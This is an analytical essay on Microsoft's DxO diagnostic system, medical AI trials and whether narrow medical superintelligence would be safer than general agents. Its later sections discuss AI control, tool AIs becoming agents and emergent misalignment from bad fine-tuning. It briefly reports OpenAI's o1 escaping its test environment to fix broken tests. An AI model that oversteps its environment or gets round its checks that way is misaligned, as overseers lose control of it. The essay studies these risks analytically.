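Schaekermann (2026) announced the paper for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat. But every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether they got on better with their doctors than they would have without it. Showing that would take a control group, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes plans for a trial with one.

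### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most comparable completed randomized trial took place in Kenya. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning, and red means a serious safety problem. The clinician decides how to respond. Unlike DxO, which runs the whole investigation, AI Consult gives a second opinion on a clinician's work.

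Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had the AI tool with those who did not. Independent doctors judged that clinicians using it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, iAfrica reported. Two patients died during the study, and reviewers thought that acting on the tool's alerts might have prevented both deaths.

The randomized trial tested whether patients recovered better when their clinicians had AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

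| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant. In absolute terms, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

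The group with AI had slightly more failures but did better after the adjustment. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that treatment fails more often at clinic A than at clinic B, and that AI reduces failures at both:

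| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients went to the clinic that had more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the Kenyan result, but it doesn't establish a benefit.

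The trial was probably too small to detect a benefit of the size that AI Consult could plausibly have. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the AI. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, it gives about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice what the trial had. The true requirement is higher still, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital stays, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

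Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove the tool is as safe as ordinary care, because the trial could not detect rare harms.

Reviewers who read 2,000 of the visit notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. The 2025 finding of fewer errors therefore seems reasonably well supported, but fewer errors did not clearly improve patients' health over two weeks. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so most errors must have made no difference within that time. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

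Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of some of the most valuable diagnoses. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart some months after the trial ended. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. During the trial, a baby sent home with such a defect undiagnosed might have seemed well on day 14.

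AI Consult ran on the older GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better. AMIE's study had a similar problem, because Google switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through to make replies faster. Trials take so long that hospitals will usually have replaced the model by the time the results come out. This is unavoidable, and a reason to look mainly for findings about how people use the advice, which should change more slowly than the models.

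### Doctors who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

Trials of doctors working with AI give some idea of *f* and *g*, the shares of correct and wrong advice that doctors accept. In an early trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

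A later trial was more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases about what to do next rather than what the disease was. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were about the same as GPT-4's alone.

The Kenyan trial shows how clinicians handled advice about real patients. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree.

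| What the officer did | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases. The officers had followed at least part of the AI's advice 77% of the time, so following only part of it was evidently often not enough. They may sometimes have had good reasons that weren't recorded in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Even so, a lot of good advice seems to have gone unused, which may partly explain why the trial found no clear benefit.

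Getting clinicians to follow more of the advice would not necessarily help, because they would probably follow more of the bad advice too. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Every doctor got suggestions from ChatGPT on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, which suggests that a short course does not fully protect doctors from bad AI advice.

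This would be a particular concern with DxO. A doctor who sees it get four difficult cases right may not check the fifth. And a doctor who can't diagnose Erdheim-Chester disease unaided is unlikely to notice when DxO wrongly diagnoses it.

Agweyu and colleagues also raise the risk that doctors who rely on such tools may, over a longer period, lose skills they no longer practice. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centers that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a potentially precancerous growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also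 quite different from working out a diagnosis. But if DxO did weaken doctors' diagnostic skills, they would be less able to catch its errors, and *g* would rise over time.

A trial of DxO could measure most of this with little extra effort. The doctor would record a diagnosis before seeing DxO's, and a final one afterward. Comparing the two would show how often doctors corrected a wrong diagnosis after seeing DxO's and how often they abandoned a right one. Having the same doctors work without DxO on some days would show whether their own accuracy was declining.

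### What regulators would require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, must advise health professionals rather than patients, and must let the professionals check the basis for its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

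A version of DxO that gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses with its reasons might fit within the exemption, but one that told patients their diagnosis directly would not. Emergency use is also harder to exempt, because a doctor who has to act within minutes may not have time to check the reasoning.

If DxO fell outside the exemption, Microsoft would need the FDA's permission to market it. Microsoft would have to show that the system was safe and effective for a stated use, though not necessarily through a randomized trial. It would also have to agree with the FDA on how it could change the underlying model. This matters because a newer model can do worse with the same instructions, as GPT-5.5 did with the baseline prompt.

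In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An independent body must assess such software before a company can sell it, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as a missed diagnosis in an emergency department could. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for these devices, but those duties don't apply yet.

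The parallel study in Boston has to meet a lower standard, because the doctors treat patients without relying on DxO. It still needs approval from an ethics board and the patients' consent, as the AMIE study did. Since neither US nor EU law automatically requires a randomized trial for this kind of software, DxO could reach the market before anyone knows whether it makes patients healthier. To find out, a hospital could introduce it in randomly chosen departments first and compare their patients' results with those in the other departments.

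## What would count as medical superintelligence

A regulator can approve a system like DxO without deciding whether it is superintelligent. "Medical superintelligence" is Microsoft's own phrase, and the company has given it a more demanding meaning over time.

### From a title to a definition

In June 2025, King and Nori put "medical superintelligence" in their title but didn't define it. In the questions and answers at the end, they wrote that clinicians' roles are "much broader than simply making a diagnosis" and include dealing with ambiguity and earning the trust of patients and families. This is slightly at odds with the title, because on their view even a perfect diagnostic system would do only part of a doctor's job.

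Suleyman (2025) partly defined the phrase that November in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay introducing a new research team at Microsoft AI. He argued, on safety grounds, for very capable AI limited to particular fields. He predicted that medical superintelligence would arrive "in the next few years". It would have "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and "highly capable planning and prediction" in working clinics and hospitals.

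"Expert level" is a lower standard than the word "superintelligence" suggests. In the same essay, Suleyman described superintelligence in general as AI that far exceeds human performance. The two descriptions are consistent if medical superintelligence is superhuman in its range, matching both cardiologists and neurologists in their own specialties, but he did not say so explicitly.

He also overstated the evidence from DxO. He wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% was their average, and the best of them scored 41%. He also wrote that doctors needed many more expensive tests than the system that reached 85%, but DxO at that setting cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did.

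Microsoft published its current definition on October 22, 2026. As Сизов relayed it in Ukrainian, medical superintelligence is the ability to outperform today's strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. This is a much harder target than Suleyman's, because the AI now has to outperform a whole health system, including in the care that follows diagnosis.

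It is unclear whether "present-day" means health systems as they were in 2026 or the strongest ones at the time of the test. The difference could be large, because the best hospitals will be using AI by then. A hospital whose doctors consult DxO is still human-led. If such hospitals count, the AI would have to do better in charge than as an assistant to very good doctors.

### Testing the definition in parts

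The definition is easier to apply when split into parts that researchers could measure separately. The wording that Сизов relayed does not include patient outcomes, but he reported that Microsoft hopes to improve them, and it would be odd to call a system superintelligent if its patients fared no better.

| Part | What a test would measure | What DxO has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Whether the AI finds the right disease, or recognizes that there is none, more often than specialists and teams do | Higher accuracy than generalists working alone on written cases of serious illness |
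| Treatment choice | Whether its plans work and suit the patient | Nothing, because SDBench ends at the diagnosis |
| Follow-up | Whether it notices in time that a treatment is failing or that the first diagnosis was wrong | Nothing, because no simulated patient comes back |
| Coordination | Whether patients reach the right people promptly, with the right information | Nothing, because DxO cannot refer a patient or hand one over |
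| Outcomes | Whether patients live longer or recover faster | Nothing so far |

DxO's results cover only part of the first row. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) listed medical images and incomplete information from patients among the things the *Science* study left out. Suleyman's "full range of diagnostics" presumably includes reading a scan or a tissue sample, but DxO receives both as written findings.

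The coordination row refers to coordination in a hospital, such as making sure that the surgeon knows which blood thinner the cardiologist prescribed and that somebody phones the patient whose biopsy found cancer. Microsoft calls DxO an orchestrator, but it coordinates five roles played by one language model.

Some invented numbers show how much the later stages can matter. Suppose that a health system diagnoses 80% of its seriously ill patients correctly, chooses the right treatment for 90% of those, and carries the treatment through properly for 70% of the patients who remain. The share who get everything they need is

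0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50%.

Perfect diagnosis would raise this to 63%. Completing treatment for 90% of patients instead of 70%, with no change in diagnosis, would raise it to 65%. So a system could be far better than any doctor at diagnosis and still do less for patients than a well-organized clinic with reliable follow-up.

Nobody has compared DxO with a whole health system. A full comparison would randomly assign patients to usual care at a leading hospital or to care in which the AI makes the decisions and the staff carry them out, then follow both groups for a year or more. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve this before much smaller studies had shown it was safe.

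A partial test of medical superintelligence is feasible now. Many hospitals hold tumor boards, regular meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a plan for each cancer patient. Researchers could give DxO the same records and ask outside specialists to compare its plan with the board's, without knowing which was which. This would test treatment choice and finally compare DxO with a team of doctors.

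According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), researchers writing in the journal also consider current benchmarks inadequate for evaluating medical superintelligence and call for standardized tests of realistic clinical tasks before hospitals deploy such systems. Testing task by task would fill in much of the table. It could still miss failures that happen between tasks, such as a test result that reaches the wrong department, and finding those probably requires studying a working hospital.

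### The Mayo Clinic model and Copilot Health

Microsoft's other health projects are aimed at several of the parts that DxO doesn't cover. The largest is a model it is developing with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, which will draw on Mayo's clinical data and its knowledge of how patients fare over time. Microsoft AI lists earlier diagnosis, more personalized treatment decisions and better outcomes among the model's aims. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals, and other organizations will get access after validation. DxO could presumably run on the model after its planned 2027 release.

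Long-term records could supply what SDBench lacks, since they show whether a treatment worked and whether the first diagnosis turned out to be correct. But Mayo Clinic attracts many patients with complicated illnesses from far away, and a model trained on their records may work less well in an ordinary clinic. Mayo plans to keep testing and refining the model through real-world use, starting in its own clinical practice, where this problem may not show up.

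Microsoft AI also calls Mayo "the world's leading hospital system", which makes Mayo an obvious candidate for the human-led system that a medical superintelligence would have to beat. But once Mayo's doctors are using the new model, Mayo can no longer serve as a comparison group that works without it. If Microsoft means to test its own definition, it should measure how Mayo's patients do before the rollout.

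Copilot Health is a consumer product that combines and explains a person's medical records, health history and wearable data. Microsoft has opened a preview to US subscribers on the Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium plans. The product could eventually help with follow-up, because it has information about people between appointments. So far, Microsoft AI has argued for its quality mostly by describing how the company develops it, with advice from hundreds of clinicians and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. That certification doesn't show that the product's answers are right. Microsoft expects the Mayo model to improve Copilot Health too.

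The company also plans to move its scattered health research teams into Microsoft AI to speed up development, Park reported. This should make it easier to connect DxO with the other projects. It will also put more of Microsoft's health research under Suleyman, who makes the company's boldest forecasts, so independent tests will be more valuable.

### Suleyman's forecasts

In autumn 2025, Suleyman told Reuters that he saw a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years (late 2027 to late 2028), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*. It's unclear whether he expected to have the system by then or only to see how to build it. He said this before Microsoft adopted the harder definition.

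In October 2026, Suleyman made two predictions, which Сизов relayed from TechCrunch. He expects Microsoft to be on the verge of a breakthrough with medical records in 2027, comparable to what AI has done for programming. Models would accurately predict how a patient's record is likely to develop, which he thinks would be enormously valuable to clinicians. He also expects health models to improve by an order of magnitude within 24 to 36 months, which means by late 2028 or late 2029. Neither prediction gives a date for outperforming the strongest health systems.

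The forecast about records is fairly plausible. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and a similar model can learn to predict the next entry in a medical record, such as a test result or a hospital admission. Experts don't have to label old records, because the records already contain the entries the model has to predict.

Using such predictions to make decisions is harder. Suppose a hospital sends everyone with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and these patients therefore survive more often than others with pneumonia. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict that they do well. If a doctor took this to mean that they could safely go home, some of them might die.

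Suleyman expects fast progress because of what he calls a flywheel. A company puts a model into use, finds out where it falls short, fixes the problems and releases a better one. He says this happened first with chatbots and then with programming, and will start in 2027 with medical records and clinical decision support.

The mechanism is real, but medicine probably gives slower feedback than programming. A programmer can often run new code and see within seconds that it fails, while a doctor may not find out that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient may recover anyway or get worse a year later at another hospital. In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, anyone who looked only at how patients were doing after two weeks would have missed most of the mistakes.

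An order of magnitude is also hard to interpret here, since an accuracy of 83% cannot rise tenfold. It could mean a tenfold fall in errors, which researchers could test. DxO on GPT-5.5 got about 13% of the CPC cases wrong, so its error rate would have to fall to about 1.3%, or four of the 304 cases. When DxO moved from o3 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about a year apart, the error rate of a single panel fell from 18% to 13%. Three more years of the same proportional improvement would bring it to around 5%.

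On this reading, Suleyman's forecast requires much faster progress than DxO has made so far, though two models are little evidence of a trend and training on Mayo's data might speed up progress. The forecast would also be hard to confirm with SDBench. Microsoft's physicians disagreed with the Judge about roughly 5% of DxO's answers, so the scoring isn't precise enough to measure an error rate of 1.3%.

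### Whether the word fits

There is a good case that the word is marketing. Microsoft used it in a title almost sixteen months before defining it. The company already sells dictation and radiology tools to clinicians and sees DxO as an extension of that work, according to Сизов. Suleyman said that the focus on medicine could set Microsoft apart from other leading AI companies. PYMNTS also repeated the phrase in a March 2026 headline, *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*, while the results were still under peer review.

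The October definition counts somewhat against this view, because DxO clearly doesn't meet it. A company that only wanted a slogan could have chosen a standard its product already met. But a distant goal is also commercially useful. Suleyman describes DxO as a step towards medical superintelligence, and almost any improvement in diagnosis could count as a step.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) call the contest between AI and doctors the wrong question for healthcare's future. They also make familiar criticisms of the 2025 study, such as its small group of doctors and its atypical cases. Their objection to the contest is right for a hospital choosing software, which mainly needs to know how well its doctors would perform with the AI. But it doesn't refute Microsoft's claim, because a system that is supposed to outperform human-led care has to be compared with that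 care.

The best argument for the word "superintelligence" is King and Nori's point about breadth and depth. An AI that is good at every field of medicine has no human equal, even if it never beats specialists in their own fields.

Take the invented specialists from the earlier example, who solve 60% of the cases in their own field and 20% of the rest, or 24% overall, and suppose that an AI solves 55% in every field. A hospital that always chose the right specialist would solve 60% and beat the AI. If the hospital chooses correctly for a share *r* of its patients, it solves

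60*r* + 20(1 − *r*) = 20 + 40*r* percent,

which is below 55% whenever *r* is less than 87.5%. The AI would therefore beat any hospital that sent more than one patient in eight to the wrong specialist. Real hospitals do better than this formula implies, because a specialist who is stuck can call another. Even so, breadth is a genuine advantage over a health system, since an AI that covers every field doesn't depend on a correct referral. But comparing DxO with individual doctors can't show whether the advantage is large enough, because in this example the AI beats every individual whether or not it beats the hospital.

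In a September 2026 *JAMA* paper, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that AI already does better than doctors at five basic tasks, including taking information from patients, diagnosis and managing chronic disease, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). For the thinking parts of medicine, they expect AI alone to provide better care than either doctors alone or doctors working with AI. If they are right, an AI could meet Microsoft's definition even when compared with hospitals that use the same AI, because the doctors' involvement would make the care worse.

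John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies they cite are only simulations and that others contradict their conclusion. He also cited February 2026 research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots, a concern for products such as Copilot Health.

Studies of doctors working with AI give only mixed support for leaving doctors out. The studies in which the model alone did as well as doctors working with it, or better, used written cases. Emanuel answers critics by saying that the paper is about where AI will be in four years, when it will be far more advanced. That is a reasonable defense of the forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is already ahead on all five tasks.

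## Whether superintelligence confined to medicine would be safer than general agents

Microsoft argues for medical superintelligence partly on safety grounds. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman wrote that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would keep control of a general superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Developers would have to align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them) and contain it (limit what it can do) forever. He expects "less severe" problems from a series of superintelligences that each deal with one field, and DxO is his main example.

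DxO runs on the same general models that companies use to build general agents. Whether it is safer than those agents depends on what exactly Microsoft confines, and the essay gives little detail about that. A program that only diagnoses disease does seem unlikely to escape human control.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call an AI system narrow for at least three reasons, which often get mixed up:

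- It has little breadth of competence, meaning that it is good at only a few subjects.
- It has little freedom to plan and act, meaning that a person decides most of the steps.
- Its actions have a short reach. For example, it can put text on a doctor's screen but can't place an order or send an email.

| System | Breadth of competence | Freedom to plan and act | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early diagnostic program for kidney disease | One group of diseases | Follows a fixed calculation | Text on a screen |
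| DxO in SDBench | As broad as the underlying model | Chooses its own questions and tests until it gives a diagnosis | A simulated patient |
| A purpose-trained medical model, such as the one planned with the Mayo Clinic | Probably broad, with extra depth in medicine | Depends on the software around it | Depends on what the hospital permits |
| A general agent | Broad | Plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision | Any files, accounts and tools its users connect |

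DxO is used only for diagnosis, but the models it runs on have general abilities. GPT-5 can still write software when DxO assigns it the role of Dr. Hypothesis. The program around the model keeps it on medicine by accepting only questions, test orders and a diagnosis. Anyone with access to GPT-5 could put it to other work by writing a different program. Nori and colleagues designed DxO to work with any capable model, so each upgrade also brings in whatever else the new model can do.

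The three meanings roughly match a list in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025). They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world before it can escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

They also describe how someone could turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened. DxO works in much the same way. It prompts a language model for the next question or test, sends the request to the Gatekeeper, and returns the result to the model. So DxO is already an agent in a modest sense, though it can't do any harm in SDBench because it can act only on a case file.

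### Medical training does not make a model narrow

Training a system only on medicine would be the obvious way to limit its competence to that field, but developers usually give a general model extra medical training, called fine-tuning. Google's MedGemma, for example, is based on its general Gemma 3 models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general tests, and presents this as an advantage because medical work often involves non-medical tasks.

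Microsoft AI doesn't specify whether the Mayo model will start from a general one. If it does, it will probably stay broad too.

A model that really knew only medicine might be safer, but developers would have little reason to build it if it were also less accurate. General models have a strong record in medicine. In 2023, another Microsoft team, led by Harsha Nori, used a prompting method called Medprompt to get GPT-4 to match or beat specially trained medical models on standard tests, changing only the way they prompted it. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Medprompt selected worked examples to suit each question, had the model write out its reasoning, and combined its answers after shuffling the order of the choices. DxO likewise changes how a model works through a problem without changing the model itself.

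Newer comparisons mostly favor general models, but they are harder to interpret. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, compared leading general models with commercial tools for doctors, including OpenEvidence, which its maker says about 40% of US physicians use. On licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

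In a report on the first version, included in the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers said the design had fundamental flaws, though the basic observation might be right. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, called the study contested and noted that little is known about whether either kind of tool helps patients.

A larger comparison by doctors found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The main score was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

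OpenEvidence ran the survey, and the questions came from its own users. On questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI created, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell to 14 points. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the evaluation. Brevity may also have lowered GPT-5.5's ratings, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

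Feng and colleagues point out that an earlier study with the opposite result, apparently the one in *Nature Medicine*, took questions from an organization's ChatGPT system and had 12 physicians grade the answers. In both studies, the winner may have benefited from questions typical of its own users. Neither result is much evidence about narrow competence anyway. Feng and colleagues credit OpenEvidence's success to engineering and customization for doctors, which don't require a model limited to medicine.

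The clearest attempt to train for depth comes from Princeton. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, on 24,000 medical questions. They generated the questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. One link might record that diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, and another that kidney disease causes anemia. A program followed up to three links, and a language model turned the path into a multiple-choice question that required connecting the facts in the right order.

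The fine-tuned model beat leading general models in all 15 categories of a test the researchers had built in the same way. On four existing medical tests, it did about as well as the model they had started from. These are the scores when each model combined several attempts at a question:

| Test | QwQ-32B | After medical fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.1% | 85.4% | −1.7 |
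| PubMedQA | 78.0% | 78.2% | +0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 71.6% | 73.3% | +1.6 |
| MMLU medical subset | 91.6% | 92.9% | +1.3 |

Dedhia and colleagues say that these tests mostly measure recall, while theirs measures reasoning. That could be right, but a model trained on questions produced by one method has an advantage on new questions produced the same way. Their results don't show that medical training produces the large, general improvement in medical ability that "superintelligence" implies. They also started with a general model, so they didn't test a model that knows only medicine.

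Lower scores for specialized models don't show that medical training is useless, because these models also tend to differ from the leading general ones in size and age, according to *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a comparison of 38 models, the general GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, far ahead of the best specialized model. But MedGemma, a fairly small specialized model, almost matched Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 5.9% against 6.4%.

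Specialized models may be weakest at planning care, which any medical superintelligence would have to do well. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma excelled at classifying disorders but scored 81.7% on management plans, while the best general models scored around 96% on open-ended tasks of this kind. A plan has to fit a patient's job, family and budget, so knowledge from outside medicine probably helps.

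For now, a hospital that wants the most capable system will probably get one with broad competence. That system would be safer than a general agent only if its freedom and reach were limited.

### Why a bounded task is easier to control

A system can have broad knowledge without being dangerous. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of machine translation. A translator works better if it knows about chemistry, history and sport, but it still only translates text. Drexler suggests thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Developers can limit each service's purpose, actions, resources and side effects.

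DxO fits this quite well. Its purpose is diagnosis, it can take three kinds of action, and its spending can be limited. The weak point is side effects, because SDBench counts only the monetary cost of a biopsy, not its harm to the patient.

A bounded task is also much easier to test. If a system gets through *n* independent cases without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 cases without a serious failure would put the rate below about 0.1%, provided that future cases resemble the test cases. A hospital can collect 3,000 cases that resemble those it will see next year. An agent that does 500 kinds of job would need 3,000 runs without a serious failure at each, or 1.5 million in total, and its users would soon give it kinds of job that the tests didn't cover.

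Regulators have the same advantage. They already approve medical software for a stated use, and a general agent doesn't have one.

Doctors can also check much of the advice, because confirming a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. Few generalists would have thought of Erdheim-Chester disease, but once DxO suggests it, a doctor can read about it and a pathologist can look for the characteristic cells. Advice to do nothing is harder to check, because no test follows that could show it was wrong. And doctors don't always check, as the trial with planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions showed.

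Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and would not try to bring about any outcome. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each is. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is right.

A Scientist AI could work surprisingly well for diagnosis. In the case of the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, it would return a probability for each condition and for each possible result of a proposed test. An ordinary program could combine these with a price list to calculate which test is worth ordering, a value-of-information calculation that DxO imitates in words. A doctor would then decide whether to order the test.

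Bengio and colleagues think a system that answers questions with probabilities would be safer than a general agent, because each question has a single correct probability given the system's theories and data. An ideally trained system therefore couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the listener, though a real one would only approximate this. Their paper proposes a research plan and doesn't test a finished system, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using one.

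Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to help with science in general, so its competence would be broad. It is supposed to be safe because it has no goals and very little ability to act in the world. They also think that people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if the agents' limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough.

They also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Such a guardrail could check each of DxO's orders before it went through. But they say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, so a hospital couldn't rely on a small, cheap model to supervise GPT-5.5.

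### How advisers turn into agents

A common objection is that AI systems that are safe because they only advise won't stay advisers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that users and developers will push "tool" AIs, which only supply information, to become "agent" AIs, which also act on it.

Part of the argument is economic. Suppose DxO takes one minute to make each decision about a patient, and a doctor takes four more to approve it. Making DxO instantaneous would cut the total from five minutes to four, while removing the doctor would cut it to one. The faster and more accurate the AI gets, the more the human check looks like the problem. Branwen gives the example of chess, where people working with computers played better for a time than computers alone. By about 2007, according to the essay, the humans' mistakes were increasingly deciding the games.

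Branwen also argues that agents are better at finding things out because they can choose what information to get next. This has some support from SDBench, where o3 could order tests and solved more CPC cases than it did when given only the presentation.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of superintelligence, goes further. It argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. In the study of emergency records from Beth Israel, o1 could only write lists of diagnoses, so the study could not have revealed any tendency to work around obstacles.

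Drexler disagrees that AI has to end up as general agents. He argues that people want services, and that a set of specialized services can do everything a general agent could. Based on DxO's evidence, I don't find either side fully convincing.

DxO became more accurate by choosing its own tests, as Branwen would predict. But it needed only a few kinds of action, and diagnosis did not require an email account or plans lasting months.

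Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. Medicine has more of both than most industries, so AI systems that only advise may last longer there than in finance or software. But the shortage of doctors adds pressure to use agents. King's strongest argument for DxO is that it could help where medical expertise is scarce, but those places also have the fewest people to check its advice.

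### Harm without a general agent

Confining a system to medicine does not guarantee that its faults stay in medicine. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general models on examples of bad medical advice. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine in up to 40% of responses, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports had similar effects.

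The advice in that experiment was deliberately harmful, and no hospital would knowingly train a model on such material. Ordinary mistakes in medical records may not have the same effect. But a developer that tested a medical model only on medical questions could easily miss the problem. The developer can address this with fairly little effort by testing the model on unrelated subjects after each round of training, even if nobody plans to use it for them.

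Limiting what a model can do also reduces the risk. If it can only send a diagnosis to a doctor, misalignment on other subjects doesn't matter much. The model could still give bad medical advice, and a doctor might follow it.

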